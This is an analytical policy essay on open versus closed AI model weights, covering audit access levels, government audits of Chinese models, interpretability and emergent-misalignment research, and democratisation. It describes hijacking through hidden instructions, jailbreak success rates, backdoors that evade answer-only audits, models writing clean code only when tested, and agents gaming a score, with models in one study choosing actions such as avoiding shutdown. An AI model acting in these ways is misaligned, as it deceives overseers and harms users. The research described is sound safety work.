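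### Who chooses the examiners, and how safe closed models are

Supporters of open weights reply that structured access lets developers control how they are scrutinised. Amodei partly agrees. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as saying that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In its June proposal, Anthropic also recognises that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. This would answer much of the objection, but only if it became law.

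In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. This is an advantage over open weights, since someone who downloads a model usually sees nothing of its training. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei included them among his principles for legislation. But as long as the arrangement remains voluntary, a company can choose its evaluators and send them away.

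Closed models can also do harm, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere. These incidents are a good reason to regulate what companies do with models before release, but not to exempt open models, since the same behaviour would be harder to stop in a published model.

Keeping a model closed gives little protection if a foreign government can steal its weights, since the thief can remove the safeguards as easily as anyone who downloads an open model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers, though it too wants regulation to focus on capability and risk. Still, a government that steals a model has reason to keep it secret, whereas an open release also makes it available to criminals, so restrictions do more against people who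 could neither steal a model nor build one.

### What each side would have to show

People who want duties based on capability would have to show that tests reliably find dangerous abilities, including those a skilled person could add by fine-tuning. To justify stricter limits on open models, they would also need evidence that the safeguards on closed models prevent a lot of misuse. Researchers could give the same model to two groups of novices, one with the safeguards and one without, and compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. If both groups did equally well, the case for treating open models more strictly would be weak.

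Supporters of an exemption would have to show that models below the threshold stay fairly harmless after capable people modify them. They would also need examples of important flaws or discoveries that researchers invited to study a closed model with good access would have missed. And they would have to show that avoiding the rules is not companies' main reason for publishing weights.

Until that evidence exists, someone has to bear the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues place it on the developer, while Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to produce evidence of added risk before they restrict open models. A developer can later publish a model it has withheld but can't take back one it has published. This is a good argument for delaying a capable model's release while testers examine it, but a much weaker one for never publishing it. Mistral's three-week plan for Large 4 suggests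 that the delay need not be long.

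## Whether open weights make independent audits possible

An audit is a structured test of whether a model meets some standard, such as fairness or resistance to misuse. Outsiders can partly audit a closed model, since any customer can ask it questions and study the answers. With open weights, auditors can also look inside the model, and they have a copy that the developer cannot change, filter or take away. So far, government audits of leading open models have relied mostly on having the copy.

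### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers) and the gradients (how much a small change to an input or a weight would change the output). It also allows fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

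An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access. It gives outside-the-box access only if the developer publishes those records too.

The Manhattan Institute mentions tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. An auditor might suspect that a coding model writes flawed code for one government ministry, and want to know whether someone trained it to do so.

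An auditor who sees only the model's answers can send the same task many times, sometimes naming the ministry as the user, and check the code for security holes. If 20% of the ordinary answers have a hole and 30% of the ministry's do, 500 requests of each kind will very probably reveal the difference. But the auditor has to suspect already that the model treats the ministry differently. A phrase that nobody would think to try may trigger a planted behaviour, or backdoor. If one request in a million contains the phrase, 10,000 random requests have only about a 1% chance of including it. So answers can prove that a backdoor exists but can't rule one out. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a model might write clean code for the auditor and flawed code for the ministry.

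With partial internal access, the auditor might see the probability of each possible next word. Naming the ministry could double the probability of an insecure command and still leave it too low to appear in most answers. With the probabilities, the auditor could detect this after a few requests instead of hundreds. The auditor can also use them to search for the phrase that triggers the insecure command, keeping each change of wording that makes the command more likely. This search fails if the probability doesn't change until a request contains the exact phrase.

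With the full weights, the auditor can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the model's chance of writing insecure code. This can turn up nonsense strings that no person would type. Some hidden behaviours are easier to trigger by altering the activations directly, because the model may have a simpler internal representation of an idea that people can word in many ways. The auditor can also change the activations that seem to represent the ministry and see whether the code improves. Fine-tuning may bring back a behaviour that the developer trained the model to suppress.

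White-box access can also provide evidence that a model lacks a bias. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. From the answers alone, the auditor can only collect examples where the chatbot didn't pander. But if a classifier can't distinguish liberal users from conservative ones using the chatbot's activations, the chatbot probably has no basis for treating them differently. This is stronger evidence than a set of answers that show no pandering, but it isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might still succeed.

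None of this shows how the flaw got into the model. To find out, the auditor would need the training data and development records. They could search the data for insecure code near the ministry's name, trace where those examples came from, and check whether the developer's testers had noticed the problem. A few bad files from a public website would suggest an accident or an outsider who planted them, while examples that an employee wrote for the purpose would suggest intent.

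Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than a model's answers alone, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit but points out its advantages. The auditor sees how the system will behave in practice, can use the same test on any model, and is less likely to cause a leak. The model's answers are often enough to test for a bias that the auditor can think of in advance. Auditors need the weights most when somebody may have hidden the behaviour they are looking for.

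### What auditors have done with open weights

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. One set of tests measured hijacking, in which an attacker diverts an AI agent from the user's task by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked R1-0528 agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

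CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The fourfold ratio therefore fits the Chinese answers better than the English ones.

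CAISI has a political interest in such results. The Trump administration directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary cited the DeepSeek findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Anyone who distrusts CAISI can download the same models and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks, but not those that use its private questions.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An auditor who asked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Casper and colleagues describe this weakness in tests that examine only a model's answers, because the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask.

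An outside audit can also check a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro implied that it was about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results and included some tests it had never published. CAISI estimates each model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. By this measure, V4 Pro had about a third of Claude Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task, although DeepSeek's figures made the two models look about equal.

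CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 22 days after the model. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Software that searched for new attacks needed more attempts against it than against other open models, but fewer than against closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack and didn't state a malicious purpose.

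### What needed the weights

All of these tests consisted of prompts and answers. CAISI had the full weights of GLM-5.2 and could have removed the model's refusals to see what it would then do, but chose not to. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since they cover only misuse through prompting. This gap is surprising because removing refusals is the obvious thing for a criminal with a downloaded copy to try.

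The weights were still useful because they let CAISI run the models on its own servers. A chatbot may avoid a political subject because of its training or because the company running it has added a filter, and an auditor has to run the model outside the company's service to tell which. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's bias appears to come from the model itself. That finding required the weights, but CAISI could have measured hijacking and jailbreaking through DeepSeek's paid service.

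Because CAISI ran the models itself, it also didn't have to send its unpublished questions to DeepSeek, which could have trained later models on them. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it had to send questions to servers it didn't control. CAISI could also check its own setup. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 to make sure that a mistake in running the model hadn't lowered the results.

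The testing of Kimi K3 shows how audits can be limited when auditors have no copy of the weights. Moonshot AI offered the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI as planning to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public.

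Public weights also let people audit a model whose developer would not have invited them to. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A rival has a motive to publish unflattering results, but CAISI had published an assessment twelve days earlier. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had broken its instructions during some tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Readers can compare the findings of three organisations with different interests, none of which needed Z.ai's permission.

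### Outside tests of closed models

Developers of closed models decide who may audit them and how. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that some companies had invited outside auditors to test their leading models, but that, as far as the public knew, these auditors had received only black-box access and limited documents. Companies have reasons to limit access, since an audit might leak their secrets or reveal flaws that damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues also note that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

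Government testers now get more access to closed models than ordinary customers do. CAISI and UK AISI tested the abilities of closed American models without the filters that companies normally place around them. They could also publish what they found. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. A cooperative company can therefore allow fairly thorough testing without publishing weights. But the agencies' reports do not describe their agreements with the companies, so readers can't tell whether a company could have delayed a result or kept it out of the report.

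A university researcher without such an agreement has to test the public product with its filters on, under the company's terms of service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for outsiders who test a model in good faith. This would help researchers who fear a lawsuit or a suspended account, but it wouldn't by itself give them the model's weights.

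Auditors could get white-box access to a closed model without its weights being released. Casper and colleagues suggest software that lets an auditor run any analysis on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing would discourage leaks. The software is still hard to design, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some kinds of internal data, and somebody would have to settle disputes about which requests are safe.

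If the law required developers to show auditors their weights, training data and internal records, auditors could examine closed models more deeply than most open ones. Anthropic's voluntary plan for outside evaluators is a step toward this. Until governments require more access, an uninvited auditor can examine the internals of a leading model only if its weights are open. UK AISI has better access to closed models than almost anyone, but it says that some of its own safety research needs weights (UK AISI, 2026).

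### Whether open developers disclose more

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which records what AI developers disclose about their models. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, shows how much an open-weight developer can leave out. DeepSeek says that it licenses some data from other companies and that it trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It says some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it didn't deliberately include such text in the final phase of that training.

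Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can't check whether OpenAI's text got into the training data by accident. An auditor would need the data and records of where it came from, and DeepSeek describes its data only in general terms. The question matters because the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models.

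One company's entry shows that a developer can publish a model's weights and still say little about how it made the model, as White and colleagues found for many open models. It doesn't show whether open developers disclose more on average. The California report describes "systemic opacity" across the AI industry about how companies acquire data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and about what effects the models have afterwards. Publishing weights doesn't disclose any of this information.

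Some important audits didn't need weights. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful material and sexual images of children that others had overlooked. They could do this because the datasets were public. A rule requiring developers to document their data would therefore add to what outsiders can learn from weights, and an exemption from it would weaken the oversight supporters of open models want.

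### From a finding to a fix

An audit of published weights may not describe the product that people use. A company that builds on an open model can fine-tune it, add filters or run a compressed version. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to its customers, but CAISI warns that Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The House committee says that companies can also rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A bank's customer may then be unable to tell that an audit of GLM-5.2 applies to the bank's chatbot. An answer-only test of the finished chatbot would be more informative.

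An audit also doesn't reveal how people use the model. Two House committees spent seven months investigating where American companies were using Chinese models, partly by requesting documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that use was widespread but hard to track. Outsiders rarely see how people use closed models either, because the developer keeps the records. Auditors of an open model can show that somebody could misuse it, but they usually can't say how often that happens.

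When auditors find a flaw in an open-weight model, nobody can make users fix it. After CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was easy to hijack, companies could switch to another model, add their own defences or, if they had the skill, fine-tune their copies without waiting for DeepSeek. But the report also showed attackers where to look, and unprotected copies stayed vulnerable. With a closed model, an auditor can report the flaw privately and publish after the company has fixed it.

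An audit can affect a model's release only if it is finished before the weights are published. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came out afterwards, when they could still help users choose a model. A developer can leave time for outside tests by offering the model as a service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but results that Anthropic and Irregular published later suggest that this didn't fix the main weaknesses.

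Finally, outsiders may never audit a model even if its weights are open. Testing takes experts, computers and money, and CAISI has devoted these mainly to the strongest Chinese models. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking because of its ability, even though the model had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Government testers may never examine a weaker model, even if many small businesses use it. An exemption for models below the frontier would therefore cover those that outside auditors have least reason to examine. Their developers may be the only people who ever test them, which matters unless the models are weak enough to need little testing.

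## How much safety research depends on open weights

Government auditors concentrate on the strongest open models, but researchers mostly use small ones. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Among papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight language model, and 47.8% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The median open model had eight billion weights, less than 1% of the size of Amazon's Ergo.

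These figures cover all language research, so the share in safety research may differ. They also record what researchers chose, which may not be what they needed. Someone comparing how politely chatbots answer, for example, could use open or closed models. Weights matter more to researchers who want to look inside a model or change it in ways its owner doesn't offer.

### Repeating an experiment

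Companies retire closed models as they release new ones. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of the papers using closed models from the three companies relied on at least one version that its developer had since deprecated, or marked for retirement. For 34.3% of the papers, developers had shut down at least one of these models by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, all of them were gone, so outsiders could no longer rerun the work that used them. Researchers also gave the exact model version in only 14% of cases.

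Researchers who keep a copy of open weights avoid this problem, though they still can't repeat the model's training without the data and code, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. Companies could also solve much of it without opening their current models, by keeping retired versions available to researchers or publishing their weights.

### Looking inside a model

At each layer, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. Many interpretability researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list x as a sum of reusable patterns:

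x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a fixed pattern, usually called a feature. Each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the number of active features, so that only a hundred or so out of 131,000 might be active at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. One feature in a Google model seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

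The guess may be wrong, so researchers test it by steering. While the model runs, they add a multiple of the feature to its activations, replacing x with x + αd. If a positive α makes the model lie more often and a negative α makes it lie less, the feature probably helps cause lying. Reading and changing activations both require white-box access, which customers of closed models don't have.

Good autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, and Google DeepMind has twice trained a large set and released it publicly. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Google's open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. The work took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covered every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and required storing about 110 petabytes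 of data. Lieberum and colleagues point out that several earlier autoencoders were for proprietary models, which made it harder for outsiders to build on them.

It is less clear how much this has improved safety. Google DeepMind credits the first release with enabling research on hallucination, on secrets stored in a model, and on training safer models. But *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also says the team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Even if sparse autoencoders do not prove useful, researchers will still need activations for whatever replaces them.

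### Training a model to misbehave

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, on thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't arise when Betley's team used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational material. It was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model.

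Researchers could have discovered emergent misalignment without open weights, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o on its servers, but explaining it was harder. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of four open models with between 7 and 27 billion weights, one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and the other on good advice about the same subject. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for the others.

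Because both copies had learned about the same subject, differences in their activations probably came from the harmfulness of the advice. Vetter and colleagues looked for features that had become more active in the bad copy, picked about 30 per model that seemed relevant, and steered with them. About a fifth caused misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B normally responds when a user tries to talk the assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it in a well-behaved copy produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Weakening a feature in the misaligned copies of Gemma 2 reduced their rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. For both Gemma models, the team used the autoencoders Google had published.

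Researchers with the weights can also intervene while a model is learning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of patterns from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same patterns to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Together these results are much better evidence that the patterns cause misaligned answers than a correlation would be. An ordinary fine-tuning service doesn't let customers run either test.

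Open models have also helped researchers to correct one another. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned the open model Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model and make it resist further bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Earlier work had also suggested that a sudden change inside the model reliably accompanies the change in behaviour, but they could not confirm this.

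### Changing what a model learns from

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it can't show how the model would have turned out if it had been trained on different text from the start. To find out, researchers have to train at least two models from scratch that differ only in their training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this to test whether leaving dangerous biology out of the training text keeps a model from learning it. The team, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments) each. Software flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small language model to identify the harmless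 ones and kept them during the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models contained much less knowledge of hazardous biology, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. Because all the models had the same design and amount of training, the filter probably explains the difference. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text did not supply the missing knowledge, although the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

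This experiment depended more on open data than on open weights. O'Brien and colleagues started from a public collection of web text and a published model design. But they released the resulting models, and another group soon built on them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline and trained three more for comparison.

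Tice and colleagues gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed chose it 31% of the time. When the researchers instead added invented stories and articles about AI behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. On a second set of questions that none of the invented documents covered, it fell from 40% to 6%.

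Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an AI chip. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour, each run would cost $50,000, so a ready-made baseline saves a research group a lot of money.

Published weights are much less useful for this research when the developer keeps the training data secret. Vetter and colleagues wanted to trace their misalignment features back to the documents that had produced them. The models' developers hadn't disclosed their training data, so the team searched a public collection of web pages instead. They found pages that activated the features but couldn't establish that the models had learned the features from those pages.

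### Searching for fixes

Small models are also useful because researchers can run hundreds of failed experiments on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks. The agents ran on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8, but the models they tried to repair were open and had two to seven billion weights.

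For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper. It then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and separate software scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

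A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore score one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. This discouraged methods that worked on only one test.

The best-scoring methods also improved the models on a hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitoring software detected cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

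Anthropic could have run this study on small models of its own, but using open ones lets outsiders check the results with the published code and the same models.

More experiments won't solve every problem in alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the results of some important alignment tasks are hard to judge, so people and AI agents may miss serious errors and become falsely confident. Chen and colleagues chose faults for which good benchmarks already existed, and cheap models to experiment on are less help where there are none.

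### What closed models allow

A company can do all of this on its own models, and sometimes more. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They identified the ten of its 2.1 million features that most strongly controlled misalignment, and the most effective of these represented a "toxic persona". They could also experiment on versions of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini without the usual safety training, and use reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad advice.

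OpenAI's study came first, and Vetter and colleagues borrowed its method. If nobody had published any weights, we would probably still know about persona features, but only because OpenAI chose to look for them and publish its findings. Nobody outside the company could have checked the internal evidence. Open models let an independent group find a similar feature in a different company's model.

Anthropic has an even clearer advantage in access to unfinished models. Chen and colleagues also tested an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Agents running on another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set produced an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Even developers that publish their finished models rarely publish the early copies an outsider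 would need for this work.

Research interfaces could replace some uses of open weights. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o without having its weights. With open models, they saved a copy every few steps and found that a model usually learned the coding task before it became misaligned. Stopping training at the right moment prevented the misalignment and kept 93% of the task performance on average. GPT-4o's basic fine-tuning service didn't give them such copies, so they couldn't watch the misalignment develop. They made the model learn more slowly instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the performance.

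A company could offer saved copies, activations and steering through a better interface, like the software that lets auditors analyse a model on the developer's servers. That would be enough for much of the work on emergent misalignment. Researchers would still need the company's permission for any experiment it hadn't foreseen, such as removing patterns during training, and the company could retire the model before anyone repeated their work.

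### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Research on small open models is less valuable if their faults differ from those of frontier models. Some findings do carry over. The persona features in GPT-4o resemble those in much smaller open models. Chen and colleagues' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practised on, though these had at most roughly 33 billion weights, around a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults in an open model with 72 billion weights. The test on Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the frontier, but the agents developed a new solution for that model, so the test doesn't show that methods found on small models work on large ones.

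Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and gave them sentences to finish, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 consistently became misaligned, DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion weights and Qwen3-235B with 235 billion. Someone who tested only models with eight billion weights might have concluded that training on insecure code was harmless.

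Vetter and colleagues, by contrast, found misalignment in every model they tried, the smallest of which had seven billion weights. They trained the models on bad advice instead of insecure code, and scored answers to eight open-ended questions, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences. The choice of questions affects how much misalignment researchers find. In the original study, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The training data matters too. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models became significantly misaligned after training on bad advice, apparently because the researchers had mixed in ordinary chat data.

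Researchers can therefore use a small model to study a fault it shows, but the absence of a fault in a small model is weak evidence that a large one won't have it. Remedies that work on a small model may also fail on a larger one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that data filtering was ineffective in a test on OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss, unlike in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. They think details of the filtering may explain the difference, but developers often don't disclose enough to tell.

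Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days, which a model with two billion weights can't do well. To study these faults, outsiders need something close to a frontier model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as a release that made such independent research possible. Yet few institutions can afford to work with very large models. Dong and colleagues found that use of open models above 70 billion weights was more concentrated in a few institutions than use of smaller ones. A grant of computing time might help other institutions more than another open frontier model would.

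### What an exemption would protect

Most of the experiments above used models far below any plausible definition of the frontier. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations (6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion), or about 1/440 of the 10^25-operation threshold in Anthropic's proposal for regulating frontier developers. Even an exemption with a very low compute ceiling would cover this kind of research.

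It is less certain that heavy duties would stop the research. Papers in Dong and colleagues' count most often used open models from Meta, followed by Alibaba, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. Most of these companies could pay for an audit of a small model, though some might not bother for a product that earns them little. Models already public would remain available, so research would suffer only gradually as they became outdated. EleutherAI has less money and publishes models mainly for research, so an exemption would matter more to it.

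An exemption would also matter to researchers who modify models. They create misaligned copies to study misalignment, and sharing those copies makes it easier for others to check the work. Such a copy should fail any sensible alignment test. A law requiring every published modified model to pass one could block useful research on models too weak to do serious harm, even if it exempted the original developers.

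An exemption would protect less safety research if the most important faults appeared only in very large models. Emergent misalignment from insecure code may already be an example, since it was consistent only in open models with more than 200 billion weights. Two models of that size, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, now rank well below the frontier. An exemption defined relative to the frontier would therefore cover new models of similar ability, but a fixed limit based on the eight-billion-weight models that most researchers use would not.

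Even under a relative exemption, outsiders would get each generation of models late. A six-month delay does little harm to research on a fault that persists from one generation to the next. The delay matters more when a fault is new, because companies may have built and released a successor before outsiders can study the cause. For new faults, early access to closed models would help more than an exemption for older open ones.

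## Whether open release spreads influence over AI

Supporters of open release want companies, governments and ordinary people to have more influence over AI. Many call this "democratising" AI, but they seldom explain the word. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) looked at research papers that discuss democratisation and found that 75% didn't state its goal.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term. Democratising use means enabling more people to use AI, and democratising development means enabling more people to help build and adapt it. Democratising profits means sharing them with people outside the companies that make AI. Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects a share in decisions about how companies build, release and use it.

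The goals of widening AI's use, development and benefits and giving the public a say in its governance can conflict. If the public wants to restrict a dangerous model, respecting that decision means less use and development. Wide benefits also don't always require wide access. Everyone can benefit from medicines discovered with an AI tool that few people need to operate, while wider access could let someone use the same tool to design poisons.

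### Wider use

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running open models at home, to find out why people run models themselves. Members wanted a model that didn't change without warning, since updates to closed models had broken their software. They also wanted fewer refusals and privacy. One used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' data.

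Running a model at home can be cheap for someone who already owns a suitable computer. One forum member calculated that processing eight billion tokens cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. At those rates, the savings would cover an illustrative $2,000 computer only after about 42 billion tokens. Another member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to become cheaper than OpenAI's service. Members complained that open models were hard to install and handled many languages less well than closed ones. The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025, and the models have improved since, but forum members are enthusiasts and most people would find installation harder.

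Most people can't run the strongest open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 6,900 times as many, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Users can reach large models through hosting companies instead. Any firm with servers can offer an open model, so hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks compete on price. The Manhattan Institute expects this competition to push prices toward the cost of computing. Users have to trust the host with their data, but they can switch hosts and keep the same model. Longpre and colleagues cite research that open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy as closed ones, yet closed models still account for 80% of usage.

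Open weights also protect users against losing access. In the summer of 2026 the United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Rai reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). The United States could not have switched off a model that foreign companies were running on their own servers. But customers who lose access don't always switch to open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Japan might turn to OpenAI, another American company with closed models, for help with its cyber defences.

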